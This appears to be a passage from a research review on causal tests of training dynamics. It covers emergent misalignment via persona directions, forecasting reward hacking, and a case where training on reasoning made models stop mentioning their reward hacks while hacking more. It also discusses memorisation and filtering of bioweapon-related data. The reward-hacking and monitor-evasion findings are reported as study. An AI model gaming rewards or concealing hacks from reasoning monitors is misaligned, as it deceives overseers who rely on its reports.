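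The evidence that internal features mediate emergent misalignment is mixed. Some misaligned reasoning models produced chains of thought that referred to adopting a "bad boy persona", which fits the idea that fine-tuning activates a character learned in pretraining. However, steering towards the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model. If emergent misalignment works through such features, it probably involves several.

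### Blocking the direction during fine-tuning

Nadaf tested mediation more directly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one as dangerously reckless and one as carefully cautious. Because the answers were the same, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. In each of four fields, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference, which formed a small subspace of the model's 5,120 dimensions. The four subspaces overlapped far more than random ones would.

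Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, replacing h with

h − UUᵀh

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. Ordinary fine-tuning produced broadly misaligned answers in 27.7% of cases, averaged over three seeds. With the persona subspace removed, the rate was 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers, while a random vector of equal length had no such effect.

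The random control shows that removing a few arbitrary dimensions does not prevent misalignment. But removing the persona subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour that fine-tuning was supposed to teach, so the model may have avoided broad misalignment only because it did not learn the behaviour from which misalignment generalises. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that the persona subspace mediates misalignment. The BERT experiments had a similar problem, because a penalty on syntactic attention also disrupted other kinds of attention.

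To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could continue training with the subspace removed until the model gives bad advice in the trained field as often as an ordinary fine-tuned model does. If the model still behaved well outside that field, the subspace would be responsible for the generalisation. If broad misalignment returned, the generalisation could also occur without the subspace.

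Nadaf also failed to replicate the original contrast between code with security flaws and the same code presented as educational. In this model, the code led to misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases without the educational framing and 4.5 to 8.0% with it, so the contrast was absent or reversed. An explanation based on what the data imply about their author therefore has less support in this model than in GPT-4o, at least for code. Nadaf tested only one model, so the results don't show whether the persona subspace plays the same role in others.

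### Forecasting reward hacking

Developers can use a prediction without answering any of these causal questions. A common target of prediction is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. Abahana (2026) tried to predict reward hacking in language models about the size of GPT-2 in *When RLHF Fails*. During training, a learned reward model stood in for human preferences by scoring the models' answers.

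Abahana compared each model's answers to the same prompt at two successive checkpoints. A transition counted as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while a separate judge, a version of Claude, rated the answer as less helpful:

ΔR > 0 and ΔJ < 0

A logistic regression predicted this label using only measurements from the earlier checkpoint, including the reward, the judges' scores, the reward model's uncertainty, the distance from the original model, and the length and repetitiveness of the answer. Its AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

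Reward hacking occurred in only 6.6% of the test transitions. The reported precision and recall imply that about 180 of the 576 transitions triggered alarms, with 30 alarms correct and 8 cases of reward hacking missed. Five out of six alarms were therefore false. An alarm alone would be a poor reason to stop a training run, but it could still be useful as a prompt for a closer look, because checking 31% of the transitions would find 79% of the reward hacking.

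The predictors can forecast reward hacking without causing it, but the correlation has to hold in new runs, and the study does not test that. Abahana split the transitions at random, so the same prompts and training runs appear in both the training and test sets. The rate of reward hacking ranged from zero in the reference models to 14.5% under the most aggressive training method. Ranking all 1,920 transitions by training method alone, using the counts in the paper, gives an AUROC of about 0.75, so much of the forecast's success could come from recognising the method.

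Chance may contribute too, because an answer that happened to get an unusually high rating from the judge will probably be followed by one with a lower rating, even if the model hasn't changed. The earlier rating can then help predict a fall that is partly noise. To test for this, Abahana could have the model answer each prompt several times at every checkpoint and average the ratings. A forecast for a training method that wasn't used to fit the regression would be a better test of the regression's practical value.

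*SimHack* (2026) poses the harder problem of predicting, before training starts, the step at which at least half of a model's attempts will involve reward hacking. The model's initial rate of hacking does not reliably predict this step. Some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach the 50% mark. The same initial model also reached it at very different times under different training recipes, and a warning sign measured only in the initial model would miss these differences.

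Forecasting reward hacking also differs from forecasting broad misalignment. Anthropic found strong and consistent misalignment in models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce this with open models, which consistently learned to cheat but showed misalignment in only some of the tests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* adds that the results varied between models and runs.

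### Training against an indicator

Once developers have a good predictor of misbehaviour, they may want to penalize that predictor during training. In Abahana's study, one predictor was the reward model's uncertainty, and some runs subtracted a multiple of it from the reward. The rate of reward hacking fell from 14.5% to about 11%, but the confidence intervals were consistent with no reduction. Developers could not have learned from the AUROC whether this penalty would work, because the AUROC describes training without the penalty.

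Training on an indicator can also make it less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words related to reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
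| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the solutions got worse. If the signs in the solutions are proportional to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the apparent improvement came from a change in how the model wrote about its hacks.

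Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, presumably to the process that scored the model. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that training pressure on the reasoning caused the decline and that longer training alone did not. But this compares only two runs, so other differences between them could have affected the size of the change.

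Suppose an honest attempt earns an average of 5 points, a shortcut earns 10, and reasoning that mentions the shortcut loses 6. An open shortcut then earns 4 points, less than an honest attempt, but a silent one still earns 10. Raising the penalty further reduces the reward for open shortcuts but doesn't affect silent ones. Şahin and colleagues had a similar problem with induction heads. When they penalized the attention pattern that identifies these heads, the model learned to copy using a different pattern.

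Training can hide a warning sign of misalignment even when no penalty targets that sign. In the open-model reproduction of Anthropic's study, some runs penalized the model for moving too far from its original output probabilities. The models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This may be because ordinary-looking reasoning is closer to what the original model would have written, which reduces the penalty.

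A regularizer that discourages movement along a persona vector might reduce the trait, or it might fail because training produces the same behaviour through directions the vector does not cover. Measurements along the vector would show the same improvement in both cases. Developers who train against one indicator therefore need another measure that does not influence training, such as behavioural tests on new prompts, to find out which happened.

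## How the cases and their experimental designs compare

The table lists the main claims from the preceding sections, with the experiment or analysis that did most to test each one.

| Claimed cause and effect | What varied | Main confounder | Deciding test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce most in-context learning | Checkpoints | A score that mostly measured copying | Training without a reward for copying | Narrowed to copying |
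| Class-selective neurons help image classifiers | Neurons and networks | Network size and depth | Lowering and raising selectivity with a regularizer | Fell, except perhaps early in training |
| Syntactic attention gives BERT its grammar | Checkpoints | Other changes during training | Suppressing and promoting it with a regularizer | Stood as a contribution, not as a necessity |
| A gradually forming circuit leads to grokking | Checkpoints | Choosing the circuit in hindsight | Removing its frequencies at each checkpoint | Stood in small networks |
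| Changes in the local learning coefficient bring new stages of training | Checkpoints | New circuits that change the coefficient | None yet | Untested |
| Sharp minima make large-batch networks generalise badly | Batch size | Number of updates | Lowering sharpness through the training settings | Fell for λ_max, open for relative sharpness |
| Low effective rank makes game-playing agents fail | Hyperparameters | Dead units | A wider sweep and another activation function | Narrowed to severe collapse |
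| More training data makes models harder to quantize | Length of training | Learning-rate decay | Separate decays from one constant-rate run | Narrowed |
| Learning-rate decay explains the scaling-law disagreement | Training setups of two studies | Warmup, tuning and the counting of compute | Correcting one feature at a time | Mostly fell |
| Larger models reason less faithfully | Model size | Accuracy | Comparing the measure with accuracy | The measure fell, the claim is open |
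| Safety work raises safety scores | Models | General ability | Correlating the scores with capability | Narrowed to some benchmarks |
| Greater capability makes representations more alike | Model size and performance | Width and depth | Shuffling the captions | Stood for nearest neighbours, open for global similarity |
| Persona directions produce emergent misalignment | Fine-tuned models | Training data | Removing the directions during fine-tuning | Stood for control, open for mediation |

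"Fell" describes the evidence for a claim and doesn't mean that a journal withdrew a paper. In many of these cases, later researchers reproduced the original correlation and then found a better explanation for it.

Other groups made most of the revisions to the original claims. Kaur and colleagues weakened Keskar and colleagues' claim about sharpness, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues weakened the claim in the two 2024 papers on quantization. Porian and colleagues largely reversed Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation of the scaling-law disagreement. Bentham and colleagues rejected the faithfulness measure, and Gröger and colleagues removed much of the evidence for global convergence. Yin and Steinhardt, and then Şahin and colleagues, narrowed the claim about induction heads, although Olsson and colleagues had already labeled their evidence for large models as correlational. Class selectivity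 is the clearest case of researchers narrowing their own claim. Leavitt and Morcos concluded in 2020 that networks don't need it, but both co-wrote the 2023 study by Ranadive and colleagues, which found that it plays a role early in training.

We can't use the table to estimate how often correlational claims fail in general, because it includes only claims that somebody followed up, and researchers are more likely to retest a claim they doubt.

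In three cases, the problem was in the measure itself (the in-context learning score, the same-answer rate or CKA), so repeating the study with more models would have reproduced the error. But these problems were among those that took the least compute to detect. Bentham et al. and Gröger et al. needed only existing models, whereas answering the questions about BERT and quantization required new training runs.

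The designs also differ in what researchers can learn from them. Conditional tests across a sweep can rule out, as explanations, the hyperparameters that researchers held fixed, and calibration against shuffled data can rule out chance similarity. A regularizer lets researchers vary the amount of a property. Clamping identifies the part of a circuit that delays the rest, and HAPAX shows what a model learns without one particular reward.

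### Repeated seeds

Researchers who train several models with different seeds learn how much of a result is due to chance, but not why the runs differ. In PolyPythias, a difference between two runs could come from the initial weights or the order of the data.

Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model to summaries of the weights to divide each training run into phases. In the 160-million-parameter model, the first phase change came at about step 2,000 for every seed. They note that such early changes may vary too little across seeds to reveal any connection with the formation of circuits such as induction heads, so researchers may need interventions instead. The 25 BERT models may have posed the same problem.

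When results do differ between seeds, a few unusual runs can account for most of the variation. In the largest PolyPythias model, the number of checkpoints that a run spent in each phase explained 99% of the variance in final accuracy, compared with 3% in the model with 160 million weights. The larger model's runs included the two with loss spikes, which account for most of the difference. The regression could also fit ten runs fairly well by chance. Its five counts always add up to the same total, so only four were free to vary, and four irrelevant predictors would explain about 44% (4/9) of the variance in ten runs.

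Comparing seeds may reveal more about individual answers than about average scores. On two science tests, the runs of each size had similar accuracy but often disagreed on particular questions. Their agreement settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A researcher could therefore test whether the runs that answer a certain question correctly share an internal property, even if all the runs have the same overall score, but any link would still be a correlation.

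### Runs forked from one checkpoint

In a forked run, researchers copy a checkpoint, continue training the copies under different conditions, and compare the results. The copies have the same weights and history up to the fork, so any difference must come from what happened afterwards. The separate learning-rate decays in the quantization study were forked runs.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used forks to find out when chance stops affecting the outcome of training. They trained two copies of an image classifier with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They then measured the error of networks whose weights lie on the straight line between the two results, W₁ and W₂:

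barrier = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½ (E(W₁) + E(W₂))

Here E is the error rate and α runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier was below two percentage points, Frankle and colleagues counted the network as stable, meaning that both copies had reached the same connected region of low error.

All but the smallest network were unstable when forked at the first step. Somewhere on the line between the two finished copies, the error rose to the level of random guessing. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, that is about 90%, compared with about 8% for each finished copy. Forks became stable after 3% of training for ResNet-20, 1.5% for VGG-16 and 20% for ResNet-50.

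Forking later also gives the copies less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same trend. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the test on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, training every copy for the full number of steps with the learning-rate schedule restarted. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the first test, so the shorter training time did not explain the stability.

Researchers could test an internal property by forking a language model just before induction heads form. One group of copies would train with the HAPAX mask, a second with a random mask of equal size, and a third normally. Each group would use several data orders so that researchers could measure how much results vary by chance. Forking also saves compute, since a copy made 80% of the way through a run needs only the remaining fifth of the training.

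The result would apply to models with that history. A fork made after a property has begun to form can't show whether the start of that process mattered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments in which poor-quality data caused permanent deficits early in training but not later. The survey also warns that two networks can have no loss barrier between them and still work differently, so researchers should compare the copies' behaviour and internals as well as their weights.

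### Difference-in-differences

Economists often estimate a policy's effect by comparing the change in a region that adopted it with the change in a region that did not. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) applies this method, called difference-in-differences, to the order of training data. It defines memorisation as the causal effect that training on a text has on the model's ability to predict that text. Measuring this effect directly would require a second model, identical except that it was never trained on the text.

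Their estimate uses texts that the model never trained on as a comparison group:

τ = (Y_after − Y_before) for the trained texts − (Y_after − Y_before) for the held-out texts

Y is the average log-likelihood of a text, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. "Before" is the last checkpoint before the model trained on the texts, and "after" is any later one. The numbers below are invented.

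| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that the model trained on | −5,120 | −5,050 | +70 |
| Held-out texts | −5,100 | −5,060 | +40 |

The model improved by 40 points on texts it had never seen because it became better at language. It improved by 70 points on the texts it was trained on, so the estimated effect of training on them is 70 − 40 = 30. Comparing the two sets of texts only at the later checkpoint would give −5,050 − (−5,060) = 10, which is too low because the trained texts were harder to begin with.

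The estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that the trained texts would have improved by the same average amount as the held-out texts if the model hadn't trained on them. Suppose the trained batch contained a lot of code, and the model was getting better at code especially fast. If the batch would have improved by 55 points anyway, the true effect is 15 points, not the estimated 30. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the model trained on either, but this doesn't guarantee that the trends would have stayed similar. Random shuffling of the data makes the assumption plausible here. The method also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens.

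Lesci and colleagues applied the method to eight Pythia models, using 100 texts from every thousand training steps. Larger models memorised more and forgot less, and the smallest, with 70 million weights, showed no lasting memorisation of individual texts. At the end of the first pass through the data, memorisation was strongest for the most recent texts. An earlier study of Pythia had found that a text's position made no difference to memorisation. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the studies used different measures and statistical methods.

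This is strong evidence that the models memorised the texts, but weaker evidence about why position mattered. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate early in training overwrites older information, while a low one preserves it. In Pythia the learning rate falls steadily after the warmup, so the model trained on later texts at lower rates. Repeating the analysis on a run with a constant learning rate would separate the effect of position from that of the learning rate.

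The method is less suitable for internal properties, because a new attention head can affect every text at once and leave no comparison group. Researchers could compare tokens that an induction head can copy with tokens that it can't, before and after the heads form. But they would have to assume that both kinds would otherwise have improved equally, which is doubtful because they differ in difficulty.

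### Filtered pretraining data

Researchers can also remove part of the training data and train a new model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology texts that could help someone build a weapon. They trained three models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, one of them on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. This removed about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a short final phase. The "weak filter" model had the same main phase, but in the final phase a classifier checked the flagged documents and let harmless ones through, so the filter removed only 5% of that phase's documents.

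O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice test partly measured guessing, because three other models could answer 405 of its 1,273 questions correctly from the answer choices alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strong-filter model 34.7% and the weak-filter model 33.9%, where random guessing would give 25%. Each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points, so filtering clearly lowered the score, but the 0.8-point difference between the filters could be chance. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities, and they resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

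The experiment establishes that the filtered documents gave the model much of this knowledge. It doesn't identify the internal structures that hold the knowledge, although O'Brien and colleagues released the models partly so that others could look for them. The training data also differed in other ways. The filtered models were trained on some text twice to keep the number of tokens equal, and the weak-filter model received other scientific documents as replacements. Training a fourth model with an equally large random set of documents removed would make it possible to measure the effect of the repetition.

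Filtering may work less well for behaviour than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models trained with it. They suggest that a model learns precise facts from a small set of documents, but can develop a tendency such as toxicity without those documents because the tendency requires no precise knowledge. If they are right, removing stories about deception from the training data would be a poor test of whether those stories make a model deceptive, because the tendency could arise from other text.

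### How interventions mislead

Imprecise interventions are less informative, and side effects are a common source of imprecision. The penalty on syntactic attention also discouraged attention to neighbouring words, and removing data can change what a model learns from the rest. "Understanding AI from the Inside" cites experiments in which deleting some people's personal information made a model memorise more of the information that remained about others.

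The best control for side effects is an equally disruptive intervention on something irrelevant. Suppose suppressing a property lowers a score by 12 points, and an equally disruptive penalty on an unrelated property lowers it by 5. About 7 points are then specific to the first property, if the specific damage and the general damage add up. The random mask in the HAPAX experiment and the random subspace in Nadaf's experiment were controls of this kind. Researchers have to check that the two interventions are equally disruptive, for example by comparing how much each raises the overall loss.

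When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts can also compensate for it, as the redundant heads did in the clamping study. Removing several parts together can reveal this compensation, but testing every combination of ten heads would take 1,024 experiments, so researchers remove whole groups instead. Compensation during training is harder to prevent. Şahin and colleagues noticed it because they measured copying itself as well as the attention pattern they had penalised. That check is essential before concluding that a model doesn't need an ability, since the model may have lost only the usual form of it. Biderman and colleagues note that a mechanism can persist across checkpoints and model sizes while the neurons that carry it out change, which is another reason to define the target by its function.

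A third problem is the strength of the intervention. Suppressing class selectivity strongly from the start of training reduced accuracy, but suppressing it mildly did no noticeable harm. An extreme intervention can show that a network needs some of a property without explaining the differences between ordinary networks. Suppose the property ranges from 30 to 36 across seeds, and a regularizer that pushes it down to 5 lowers the score by 20 points. If the effect is proportional, the natural range could account for about 4 points of difference between seeds. If the harm starts only below 15, the natural range accounts for none. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to measure the natural range first and then test several strengths, including some that keep the property within it. Steering has the same problem, because researchers can move a model's activations much farther than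 fine-tuning would.

Finally, researchers often use small models as substitutes for large ones. Nearly all the training-time interventions in the table used models with at most a few billion weights, and some used two-layer networks. In Yin and Steinhardt's comparison, for example, the smallest model would have been a poor guide to the larger ones. To control for this, researchers can repeat the intervention at several sizes, check whether the effect shrinks, and then predict the result at a larger size before testing it.

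Lesci and colleagues could predict the pattern of memorisation in the model with 12 billion weights from the one with 410 million, but less well from those with 70 and 160 million. They suggest that unstable training in the two smaller models may be the reason.

Results may also fail to carry over to new inputs. Joshi and colleagues describe interventions that suppress a behaviour on the test prompts but are unreliable on other prompts. Researchers should therefore use one set of prompts to choose the part to remove and a clearly different set to measure the effect.

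### The case for training experiments

Biderman and colleagues argue that AI research relies too much on correcting models after training. Safety training is often brittle. Further fine-tuning on harmless data can undo it, and putting a forbidden question in the past tense can get around it. They propose that researchers learn to predict training, intervene in it and eventually design it.

An example from Biderman and colleagues shows how far developers are from being able to design a model's behavior. Suppose developers want the share of women in an image generator's pictures of each profession to match the share of women in that profession in the United States. Giving women the same share of the training images doesn't achieve this, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does. Developers need to know how much the output would change if they changed the data, and a correlation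 between the two doesn't establish that.

Research on memorisation is their example of steady progress. The Pythia paper predicted that models would better memorise texts seen later in training, but found no such effect. Better methods, including difference-in-differences, later supported the prediction. The case shows that trusting a missing correlation can be as much of a mistake as trusting a false one.

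Biderman and colleagues accept that some developers need quick fixes and can't wait for a theory. They also argue that neural networks aren't too complex or too random to have a theory, since scaling laws already predict loss fairly well and fields such as genetics and thermodynamics have successful theories of random processes.

### The cost of experiments and the use of correlations

"Understanding AI from the Inside" says that researchers rarely manipulate pretraining data at realistic scales because it is too expensive, and names the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues as a notable exception. Each run in that experiment took about 15,600 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor), and the contract for all the project's pretraining cost $476,000. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the main training run for an open model with 70 billion weights took about 6 million GPU-hours on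 15 trillion tokens. Comparing three such models would take about 18 million GPU-hours, or 90 million with five seeds per condition.

Fine-tuning experiments take far less compute than pretraining experiments. The attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their models took about 17 hours on two GPUs, while training one of the models took about 460 times as many GPU-hours. Compute is therefore a much weaker objection to experiments on emergent misalignment than to experiments on pretraining. Public models also let many teams use the same pretraining runs, for example by studying the filtered models or the roughly 7,000 checkpoints that PolyPythias added.

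When researchers lack the resources for an experiment, several correlations can still reasonably guide what they study next. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a property causes an outcome, and that each correlation they find is three times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. The initial odds are 1 to 4. Three independent correlations multiply those odds by 27, which raises the probability to about 87%.

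That calculation is valid only if no single confounder could explain all three correlations. If all three come from checkpoints of runs in which everything improves with time, the second and third add almost no evidence, and the probability stays near 43%. One correlation across checkpoints, one across seeds and one across datasets would be stronger evidence, because training time can't explain all three.

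Biderman and colleagues use similar reasoning when they call induction heads a success story and say that researchers can be confident in a link that holds throughout training and across settings. The history of that claim suggests more caution. The link appeared in many models, so chance was an unlikely explanation, but every model was evaluated with the same score, so their agreement did not test whether that score measured in-context learning well. A second measure, based on tasks that copying can't solve, would have added more evidence than another 30 models and required far fewer resources.
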